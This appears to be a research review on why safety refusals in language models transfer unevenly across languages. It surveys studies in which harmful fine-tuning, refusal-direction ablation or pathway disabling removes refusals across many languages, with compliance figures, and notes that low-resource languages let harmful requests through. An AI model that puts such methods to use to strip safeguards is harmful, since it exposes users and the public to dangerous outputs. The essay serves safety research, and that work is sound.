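The researchers also ran a causal test, replacing only the shared weights in the original safety-trained model with their values from the English fine-tuned copy. If these weights did not affect refusals, the violation rate would hardly have moved. They then repeated the harmful English training with the shared weights frozen, looked for a new set of shared weights in the resulting model, and transferred that set to the original model in the same way. The table shows the violation rates.

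| Model | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, original | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| With the shared weights | 31.7% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| With the new set found after freezing | 30.5% | 23.2% | 16.2% | 30.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1, original | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| With the shared weights | 38.1% | 41.3% | 23.8% | 27.0% | 24.4% |
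| With the new set found after freezing | 37.7% | 40.8% | 31.1% | 34.9% | 22.4% |

The shared weights alone reproduced between 37% and 70% of the rise caused by full fine-tuning, depending on the model and language. For Llama-3.1, the researchers chose these weights using examples in English, French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog, so four of the five test languages were not used in the selection. The effect on behaviour in those four languages is better evidence of sharing than the overlap percentages. However, the shared set in Llama-3.1 included nearly all of the top 20%, so it was not a small core.

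Freezing the shared weights didn't protect the model, because harmful training changed other weights instead and raised violation rates about as much. Under Poppi and colleagues' formula, a frozen weight has a Δ of zero, so it scores zero and cannot enter the top 20%. The lack of overlap between the new set of weights and the old one, which they emphasise, was therefore guaranteed and is not informative.

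This result is evidence against the idea that the model stores safety in one place. If refusals were stored in the shared weights, keeping those weights intact should have preserved the refusals. Changing the shared weights is evidently enough to weaken refusals, but changing other weights can weaken them too. The model computes a refusal across all its layers, and a change in one place can cancel what it has computed in another. The languages may therefore share a stage of that computation, which changes to many different weights can disrupt.

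The researchers suggest instead that few weights with safety information remained after freezing, when the sets for the different languages were 99.9% identical. But in that case, the new set should have done much less damage than the old one.

### A refusal direction common to many languages

If the languages share a stage in the computation, it should show up in the activations. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* looked for it using harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. For each language, the study computed a refusal direction from the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests.

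To test whether refusals depend on this direction, they removed its component from the model's activations and counted how many of 572 harmful requests per language the model then answered. Compliance rose sharply in every language, in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. If each language had its own refusal mechanism, removing the English direction would have left Korean refusals unchanged.

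Directions computed from other languages had a similar effect to the English one. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests brought compliance close to 90% or higher in all the languages in which the models normally refuse. Strengthening the English, German or Thai direction reduced compliance to almost zero in most languages. Both interventions also worked in Yoruba, the language in which the models refused least, but less completely. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the English direction raised compliance with harmful Yoruba requests from 57% to 87%, while strengthening it instead lowered compliance to 28%.

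These tests show that refusals in many languages depend on a common part of the activations, but the model may still have more than one way to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Their cosine similarities were typically only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet steering the model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests of all kinds. The paper attributes this to a shared core with additional features for each kind of refusal. A direction that works in 14 languages could be that core, and the additional features might differ between languages.

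### Languages in which the model seldom refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after each direction was removed.

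| Direction removed | Tested in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |

Belarusian behaves much like English, although the model complies with a quarter of harmful Belarusian requests to begin with. The Bashkir and Tajik directions are much weaker, but removing the Tajik direction still nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian and raised it from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. These figures don't fully support Ivanova's conclusion that the two directions fail to change refusals reliably in any language.

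The weakness may also come partly from the measurement. A model that answers 92% of harmful Tajik requests produces few refusals from which to compute a direction, so the estimate could be poor even if a good direction exists. Ivanova found signs of this in Bashkir, where the direction most resembled the English one at a later layer than the test used.

Applying the English direction to these languages is more informative. When Ivanova strengthened it, compliance with harmful requests fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Harmful requests in both languages can therefore engage much of the same refusal mechanism as English ones, but they usually don't. This result comes from one model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports similar results for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba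 and Igala, all spoken in Nigeria. Activations from English restored refusals in all four languages, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the transfer failed when the model's starting refusal rate was very low or very high.

### Why harmful requests fail to trigger a refusal

If many languages share the direction, something else must explain why models refuse harmful requests in English but comply in Yoruba. The 14-language study proposes that models separate harmful requests from harmless ones less well outside English. It measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group, based on the model's activations. A score of 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score of 0 means they overlap.

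| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in every model, as the explanation predicts, but the other languages don't fit it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the groups are further apart in Yoruba than in German, yet the model complied with most harmful Yoruba requests and only 3.5% of German ones. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same reversal.

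Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, using 23 languages and three models of similar size. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The researchers computed a single harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages, then scored each request by how far its activations lay along that direction.

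The scores still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in the low-resource languages. The AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, exceeded 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model seldom refused. Guessing would give 0.5. The refused requests alone can't explain such high values. If a model refused a quarter of harmful requests and only those stood out from harmless ones, the AUC would be about 0.63.

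Aziz and colleagues found that the scores shifted downward in all three models. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses requests that score above 5. Harmful English requests average 8 and harmless ones 1, so the model gets most of them right. Harmful Swahili requests average 4 and harmless ones −1. A cut-off of 2 would still separate the two Swahili groups well, but most of the harmful requests fall below 5, so the model answers them.

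They then set a new cut-off for each low-resource language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. They strengthened the harmfulness direction when a request scored above the cut-off and removed it otherwise. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 points in the unmodified models to 54.5 points, so the cut-off was part of the problem. But the models still answered some harmful requests after the researchers had strengthened the direction, and how often this happened varied between models.

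The silhouette scores and the AUC figures can both be right. The silhouette score uses distances across the whole activation space, where requests also differ by topic, length and wording, so two groups can look mixed there and still separate cleanly along one direction. The result from Aziz and colleagues is more relevant to refusal, because removing the direction they identified also made the models stop refusing in high-resource languages.

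Their title still overstates the evidence. The harmful requests came from safety tests such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so the scores may partly reflect topic. A model could detect that a Khmer request mentions explosives without identifying what the user wants. A harder test would use the harmless requests that Neuwinger and colleagues built, which have almost the same wording as harmful ones. In English, the harmfulness score used by Zhao and colleagues also missed many of the harmful requests that newer models had wrongly answered. Models probably fail to recognize some harmful requests and recognize others but answer them anyway, in proportions that probably vary with the model and the language.

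### Shared pathways

Miao and colleagues looked for the neurons that connect recognising a harmful request to refusing it. They studied Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in English and nine other languages. In each language, they picked the neurons that contributed most to refusing harmful requests and dropped those that were just as important for harmless requests. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if the pair tended to be active together on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, or if changing the first altered the second by more than changing a random neuron would. The linked neurons make up that language's *safety pathways*. Its *shared pathways* are the ones it has in common with English.

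To test whether the pathways matter, the researchers disabled them by replacing their activations with the average values from harmless requests. As a random control for each experiment, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen pathways. The table shows violation rates averaged over the languages other than English.

| Model and test | Before | All pathways disabled | Shared pathways disabled | Random controls |
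|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 31.4% | 60.3% | 52.7% | 34.3% and 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 61.2% | 53.7% | 41.2% and 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | 32.5% | 82.7% | 91.7% | 32.7% and 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 77.4% | 79.0% | 45.1% and 44.1% |

Disabling the shared pathways raised violation rates in every case, while the random controls had little effect. Languages with more shared pathways started with lower violation rates, and disabling those pathways raised their rates more. This fits the idea that a model is safer in a language when harmful requests in that language reach the mechanism the model uses for English.

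The controls are not very demanding, though. Most randomly chosen neurons contribute little to any answer, so disabling almost any set of important neurons would have a larger effect. Neurons that matter equally for ordinary answers would have been a better comparison. In Qwen3, disabling the shared pathways did more damage than disabling all the pathways, even though the full set includes the shared ones. Disabling the full set may have garbled some answers, so that the judge no longer counted them as harmful, or some of the other pathways may normally work against refusal. Counting the garbled answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

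### Sharing a pathway does not guarantee transfer

Miao and colleagues then trained the models by updating only the weights in safety pathways. With English data alone, Gemma-2-9B's violation rate on AdvBench, averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili, fell from 3.80% to 1.16%. The model already refused almost everything in all five languages before this training, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears against the view that safety training transfers poorly. The training strengthened existing refusals, whereas *The Language Barrier* tried to create them in a base model. The fall on MultiJail, from 12.3% to 3.9%, is more impressive, though there too the model already refused most harmful requests.

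English-only training appeared to halve Qwen3-8B's violation rate on MultiJail, but this result is less certain. The final rate was 23.4%, but the paper gives three different starting rates, 15.2%, 28.1% and 43.9%, in comparisons that cover different languages. The 15.2% figure is in the same table as the final rate, and by that baseline English training made the model worse. The starting rates for AdvBench and MultiJail may be swapped in that table, since Qwen3's rate is higher on MultiJail than on AdvBench in every other comparison in the paper. If so, the MultiJail rate hardly changed. Adding data in the other languages lowered it to 8.3%, and Miao and colleagues conclude that safety knowledge from English does not carry over reliably without such data.

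Their appendix explains how this can happen even when languages share pathways. Consider a small training step on English data, with step size η. The resulting change in the loss on Swahili safety examples is approximately

change in Swahili loss ≈ −η × (*g*<sub>Swahili</sub> · *g*<sub>English</sub>),

where each *g* lists the gradients of that language's loss for the weights being updated, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up. Training in English helps in Swahili only if the sum is positive.

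Suppose two weights are involved and the English gradients are (2, 1). If the Swahili gradients are (1, 0.5), the products sum to 2.5, and English training makes the model safer in Swahili. If they are (1, −2), the sum is zero, and English training has no effect on safety in Swahili. If they are (−1, −0.5), the sum is −2.5, and English training makes the model less safe in Swahili. The overlap is complete in all three cases because both languages use the same two weights. Only the signs and sizes of the Swahili gradients differ. The localization score of Poppi and colleagues discards the sign, so their overlap figures cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

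As a check, Miao and colleagues compared how neurons in the shared pathways responded to harmful and harmless requests in each language. The pattern resembled the English one in all nine languages and all three models, and more closely than in random pathways. The resemblance was generally weaker in languages with less pretraining text, such as Nepali. This supports their account only indirectly, because the comparison used activations rather than the gradients in the formula.

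They also left one language at a time out of the training data for Gemma-2-9B. On MultiJail, the violation rate in the omitted language fell from 13.7% to 2.9% for Nepali and from 10.2% to 1.9% for Korean, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% for Bengali. Training in several languages can evidently reduce violations in an omitted language, though the size of the reduction varies widely.

### Does everything pass through English?

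One explanation for why languages share so much is the *English-pivot hypothesis*, which holds that the model in effect translates its input into English, works on it there, and translates the result back. The idea comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024). They read out Llama 2's provisional next word at each layer during tasks in other languages, such as translating a French word into Chinese. In the middle layers, the English word was often more probable than the correct Chinese one, which became more probable only near the final layer. Wendler and colleagues preferred a weaker reading, in which the middle layers represent concepts in a form that belongs to no language but is closer to English than to others.

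Poppi and colleagues use this work to explain why the sets of weights in Llama-3.1 overlapped so much more after English training than after French or Hindi training. Qwen-2 shows little of that pattern, with overlaps of 45.8% for English, 44.2% for Italian and 40.7% for Chinese. A preference for English may therefore be particular to Llama, or the Llama result may be due more to how overlap is measured.

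The direction experiments fit several explanations. German, Chinese and Thai directions affect English refusals about as strongly as the English direction affects refusals in those languages, which suggests that English has no special role. But if the model converted every request into something like English before deciding whether to refuse, a direction computed from German requests would in effect be an English one and would work equally well. Aziz and colleagues found that in Qwen and Gemma, removing a direction pooled from ten languages reduced refusals more than removing the English one. This is slight evidence against the idea that the models represent harm in an English form, though a pooled direction may just contain less noise.

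Researchers still disagree about how much the original finding shows. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* cites it as evidence that models often rely on English as a pivot, while Aziz and colleagues cite it, along with later work, only for the claim that languages share representations of meaning. The refusal experiments support this weaker claim, and their results can be explained without an English pivot. Models whose dominant language isn't English would provide a better test. If the pivot hypothesis is right, a model pretrained mainly on Chinese should have a middle stage that resembles Chinese, and safety training in Chinese should spread further than safety training in English.

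## What the asymmetry shows about a shared representation of safety

One explanation for the asymmetry between harmful and safety fine-tuning is that all of a model's languages use the same refusal mechanism, and some reach it only weakly. Damage to the mechanism would then affect every language, but repairing it would not help a language whose requests barely reach it. The argument has three steps:

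1. Harmful training in one language removes refusals in many.
2. Safety training in one language adds refusals unevenly.
3. The best explanation is one refusal mechanism, which harmful requests reach with different strength in different languages.

### Support for each step

There is good evidence for the first step, that harmful fine-tuning in one language weakens refusals in others. Yang and colleagues removed refusals in Chinese and French by fine-tuning on 100 English examples, and Poppi and colleagues found the same spread from each of nine training languages. But the claim would fail if harmless training dialogues did just as much damage, because the harmful content would then not be the cause. If refusals in languages such as Hausa survived, the claim would hold only for languages with plenty of training text.

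The second step depends heavily on the model. In *The Language Barrier*, Llama 2's transfer ratio from English to Chinese was 0.79 for harmful training and 0.19 for safety training. The asymmetry nearly disappears on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where the English safety training by Krasnodębska and colleagues worked well in every language they tested. Harmful training also spreads unevenly, as the smaller rise in Bengali on Qwen-2 showed. The asymmetry is therefore a matter of degree, and if both kinds of training spread equally in a fair comparison, the third step would have no asymmetry to explain.

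The third step relies on evidence from the models' activations. Changing one refusal direction affects refusals in many languages, and other results suggest that harmful requests differ in how strongly they activate it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that the activations of harmful requests the models answered fell between those of refused requests and harmless ones. Shifting refused requests toward the answered ones, by the average difference between the two groups, made the models answer 20% to 70% of them, and shifting answered requests the other way made the models refuse nearly all of them.

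Kompella and Mahajan measured the strength of the harm signal more directly in Sarvam-30B. The average difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the five Indian languages, but it pointed in almost the same direction in all six. The researchers then took harmful Indian-language requests that the model had answered and strengthened this harm direction throughout its answers. With this change, the model refused 65% of them, but only 4% of harmless requests. A change of the same size in a random direction led to refusals in about 13% of cases.

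However, the same study found that English and the Indian languages use largely separate components in the last layers, where the model writes the refusal. Poppi and colleagues also found that freezing the shared weights did not protect refusals. The third step is therefore plausible only if "mechanism" means a shared stage of the computation, rather than a single set of weights or the whole process from reading a request to refusing it.

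### A threshold model

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a shared representation could produce the asymmetry. Suppose a model gives each request a score and refuses when the score is above a threshold of 0.4. The same harmful request scores 1.0 in English, 0.9 in Italian, 0.6 in Bengali and 0.2 in Swahili. An alarming but harmless English question, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, scores 0.3.

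| Threshold (invented) | English, 1.0 | Italian, 0.9 | Bengali, 0.6 | Swahili, 0.2 | Harmless English, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, at the start | refuses | refuses | refuses | answers | answers |
| 1.1, after harmful training | answers | answers | answers | answers | answers |
| 0.95, after weak safety training | refuses | answers | answers | answers | answers |
| 0.4, after stronger safety training | refuses | refuses | refuses | answers | answers |
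| 0.15, after still more | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

Harmful training raises the threshold to 1.1, above every score, which removes every refusal at once. Restoring the threshold to 0.4 brings back the refusals in English, Italian and Bengali, but the model still answers the Swahili request, as it did at the start. To refuse that request, the model needs a threshold below 0.2, but then it also refuses the harmless English question.

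The result also depends on how strong the training is. Lowering the threshold from 1.1 to 0.95 restores refusals only in English, so the transfer ratio is zero for every other language even though all the languages share the threshold. The results of weak safety training can therefore look like a lack of sharing. This may have happened in *The Language Barrier*, where the English harmful rate was still 43% after English training.

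Real models show a similar trade-off. Aziz and colleagues set a new cut-off for each low-resource language and reported refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, before and after the change. The table gives their results for Swahili.

| Model | Harmful refused, before | After | Harmless refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.9% | 56.6% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.2% | 96.7% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
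| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.6% | 53.7% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

A separate cut-off for each language can avoid the refusals of harmless requests in the last row of the invented table, because harmless Swahili requests tend to score lower too. With AdaSteer, an earlier and cruder method that the researchers adapted to the same data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 83.4% of harmful Swahili requests but also 79.2% of harmless ones.

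A single threshold doesn't explain all the findings. Across the six low-resource languages, the models still answered many harmful requests after the threshold was changed. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 93.7% of these requests harmless, so a better threshold might have caught them. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 67.8% of them. The model answered those even with the direction strengthened, so something after the threshold must have failed.

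If a single threshold applies to every language and harmful requests score lower in Bengali than in English, the model should never refuse more of them in Bengali, wherever the threshold is. But after fine-tuning on harmful English data, Qwen-2 gave fewer harmful answers in Bengali than in English. Garbled answers might explain this.

Krasnodębska and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was safer in English than in Latvian after safety training in English, but much safer in Latvian than in English after safety training in Latvian. Moving one threshold cannot reverse which language is safer, so safety training must also change something specific to the training language, perhaps by strengthening that language's signal. Adding this language-specific change makes the explanation more realistic but harder to refute, because almost any pattern of transfer would fit some mixture of shared and separate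 changes.

### Rival explanations

Removing refusals may simply be easier than adding them, even within one language. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls a model *elastic* if a small dataset can undo what a much larger one taught it in post-training. The proposed reason is that models return easily to their pretrained behaviour because pretraining uses far more data than post-training. According to a summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training that reversed alignment consistently had a lower loss than training that produced it. Models trained on more well-behaved examples also behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on bad ones.

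This explanation doesn't require languages to share a representation of safety. It predicts that adding refusals in English takes more English examples than removing them. The published figures are compatible with that, but none of the studies described here compared the two with equal numbers of examples. Elasticity also doesn't explain why English safety training helped Llama 2 so much more in English than in Chinese. If adding refusals is equally hard in every language, the difficulty mostly cancels out of the transfer ratio. It could still matter if it left the training too weak to affect languages with lower scores.

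A second rival explanation is that harmful training teaches general obedience. This is plausible because the dialogues used by Poppi and colleagues include an instruction to comply. If it is right, training on harmless dialogues with the same instruction should remove nearly as many refusals, and the model should also stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. No published result tests either prediction with that data. Hawkins and colleagues found that harmless training has uneven effects and sometimes makes models refuse more, so further training by itself does not reliably teach obedience.

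Research on narrow harmful training also counts against one general switch. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rewrote training sets in another format, for example turning bad medical advice into code, and the resulting misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. A model that had learned only to be generally bad or obedient should have been less sensitive to format. However, the paper measured malicious answers to ordinary questions, which may spread differently from compliance with dangerous requests. If obedience does explain the spread, what the languages share concerns following instructions and may have little to do with safety.

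Models also refuse fewer harmful requests in some languages than in others, which limits how far compliance can rise. Ivanova corrected for this by dividing each rise in compliance by the largest rise possible. Removing the English refusal direction from Qwen2.5-14B raised compliance by 75 points in Belarusian but only 7 in Tajik, where the model already answered 92% of harmful requests. The corrected values are 1.00 and 0.89, so the model lost nearly all its refusals in both languages. The Tajik value is based on few refusals, but a small raw rise is poor evidence that a language has a separate refusal mechanism.

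If this rival explanation held for harmful fine-tuning, the differences between languages would disappear after the correction. In Qwen-2 they don't, since Bengali still comes out well below Italian. On its own, the explanation also gives the wrong prediction for safety training, because a language with no refusals has the most to gain. It explains why harmful training seems to do little in a language such as Tajik, but not why safety training may add little there.

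The strongest alternative explanation for the asymmetry is that the experiments started from different models. Harmful training usually began with a model that already refused harmful requests, while *The Language Barrier* began with a base model and tested lower-resource languages, such as Kamba and Hausa. If such differences cause the asymmetry, it should shrink when safety training starts from a model that once refused, as it did in the experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues. The 70-billion-parameter model still gave some harmful answers, so earlier safety training does not guarantee even transfer across languages. But on the present evidence, differences between the experiments could account for much of the asymmetry.

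### A concept of harm or a habit of refusing?

Even if the third step is right, the languages could share a concept of harm or only a habit of refusing. A shared concept would be an internal signal that tracks whether a request is harmful, whatever its language or wording. A shared habit would be a common way of producing refusals, which different cues could trigger in different languages.

The ease of removing refusals across languages doesn't prove that a model has a shared representation of harm. Suppose a model had nine separate detectors, each responding to alarming words in one language, and all nine triggered the same refusal step. Disabling that step would remove refusals in all nine languages.

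Wide transfer of safety training doesn't prove that a model has a shared representation of safety either. If a model represents the English and Italian words for "bomb" similarly, teaching it to refuse English requests about bombs could make it refuse Italian ones too. It might also refuse an Italian question about how bomb disposal works. In that case, the training would have spread through a shared representation of the topic, without the model distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

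Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of risk, while the refusal directions for those risks are more alike. A model may therefore recognise fraud and violence in different ways but refuse both in much the same way. These experiments were in English, so they don't show whether languages share the concept of harm, the habit of refusing, or both.

The near-parallel refusal directions in the 14-language study are also better evidence for a shared habit of refusing than for a shared recognition of harm. Before computing each direction, the researchers discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. The comparison therefore shows that refused requests look alike across languages, but it leaves out many cases in which a model might have recognised harm and answered anyway.

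Aziz and colleagues argue that recognition itself carries over to low-resource languages, but their harmless requests were easy to tell from the harmful ones by topic. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applied it to machine translations into nine languages. In the easy test, the harmless requests were everyday instructions. In the hard test, they came from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmful requests that resemble them. The table gives the AUC, where guessing would score 0.5.

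| Tested in | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In French, the English classifier worked almost as well on the hard test as on the easy one, but in Amharic it was barely better than guessing on the hard test. High scores on the easy test therefore don't show that a model has a usable concept of harm in a low-resource language.

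Translation errors don't seem to explain the whole drop. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and scored their similarity to the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored similarly, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, this check can miss an over-literal translation of a phrase such as "kill the lights", which can sound dangerous or meaningless in Telugu yet return to English intact. How many fragments a model splits each word into also accounts for some of the difference between well- and poorly resourced languages, and nine languages are too few to separate these influences. The paper describes XSTest's harmful half as "safe requests", which is probably a slip, since that would leave nothing harmful to detect.

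These results are also an uncertain test of the concept because the classifier may partly have learned to detect a coming refusal. Balani and Panda say that it targets harmfulness, but they took the activations after the markers that close the user's turn, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that point mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. The classifier's failure in Amharic could therefore mean that the model has a weak habit of refusing, a weak concept of harmfulness, or both.

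Kompella and Mahajan's results give more support to a shared concept of harm. They found similar harm directions in six languages, and topic is a less likely explanation because they paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. But their model was built for those languages. A shared concept is therefore plausible among languages a model handles well, but the evidence that it extends to Amharic or Swahili is weak.

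A more direct test would adapt Zhao and colleagues' follow-up question about whether a request could cause harm. Researchers could shift the activations for a harmless Telugu request along the English harmfulness direction, then ask the question in Telugu. If the model's answer changed, that would be better evidence for a shared concept than another refusal, because the model could have learned to refuse without assessing harm.

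### A matched experiment

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train the same model both toward safety and away from it. They could start with a base model, teach it to follow instructions in English, Italian, Bengali and Swahili without any safety examples, and then give one copy safety training in all four languages. The versions with and without safety training would be two starting points with the same pretraining. A third would be a safety-trained copy that had lost its refusals through harmful training.

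Harmful training would start from the safety-trained copy, and safety training would start from each of the other two copies. Each run would train in one language, and both kinds of training would use the same requests, method and numbers of examples. The main experiment would need 144 runs, covering four training languages, three conditions and four amounts of data, with three repeats of each combination. A control using harmless dialogues, with and without an instruction to comply, would test the obedience explanation.

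Every run would need tests in all four languages that measure refusals, harmful answers, confused answers and over-refusal. With 500 harmful requests per language, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

Equal numbers of examples do not guarantee equally strong training, so the researchers should also compare runs that have the same effect in the training language. The explanations make different predictions for that comparison, and more than one could be right.

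| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| One shared threshold | At any given English refusal rate, the Bengali rate is the same whether refusals are being removed or restored |
| Removing is easier than adding | Restoring English refusals takes more English examples than removing them |
| General obedience | Harmless dialogues with an instruction to comply remove nearly as many refusals as harmful ones |
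| No safeguard to lose | Swahili loses few refusals, but the same share of its original refusals as English |
| Different starting models | Safety training spreads poorly from the copy that never refused, and well from the one that lost its refusals |

The first prediction is the most direct test of the third step. Suppose harmful English training lowers the English refusal rate to 50% and the Bengali rate to 30%. The English rate then falls further, and safety training in English brings it back up to 50%, but the Bengali rate is now only 10%. One shared threshold could not produce both results. If confused answers and over-refusal did not explain the difference, the harmful training would have damaged something specific to Bengali that the safety training did not repair.
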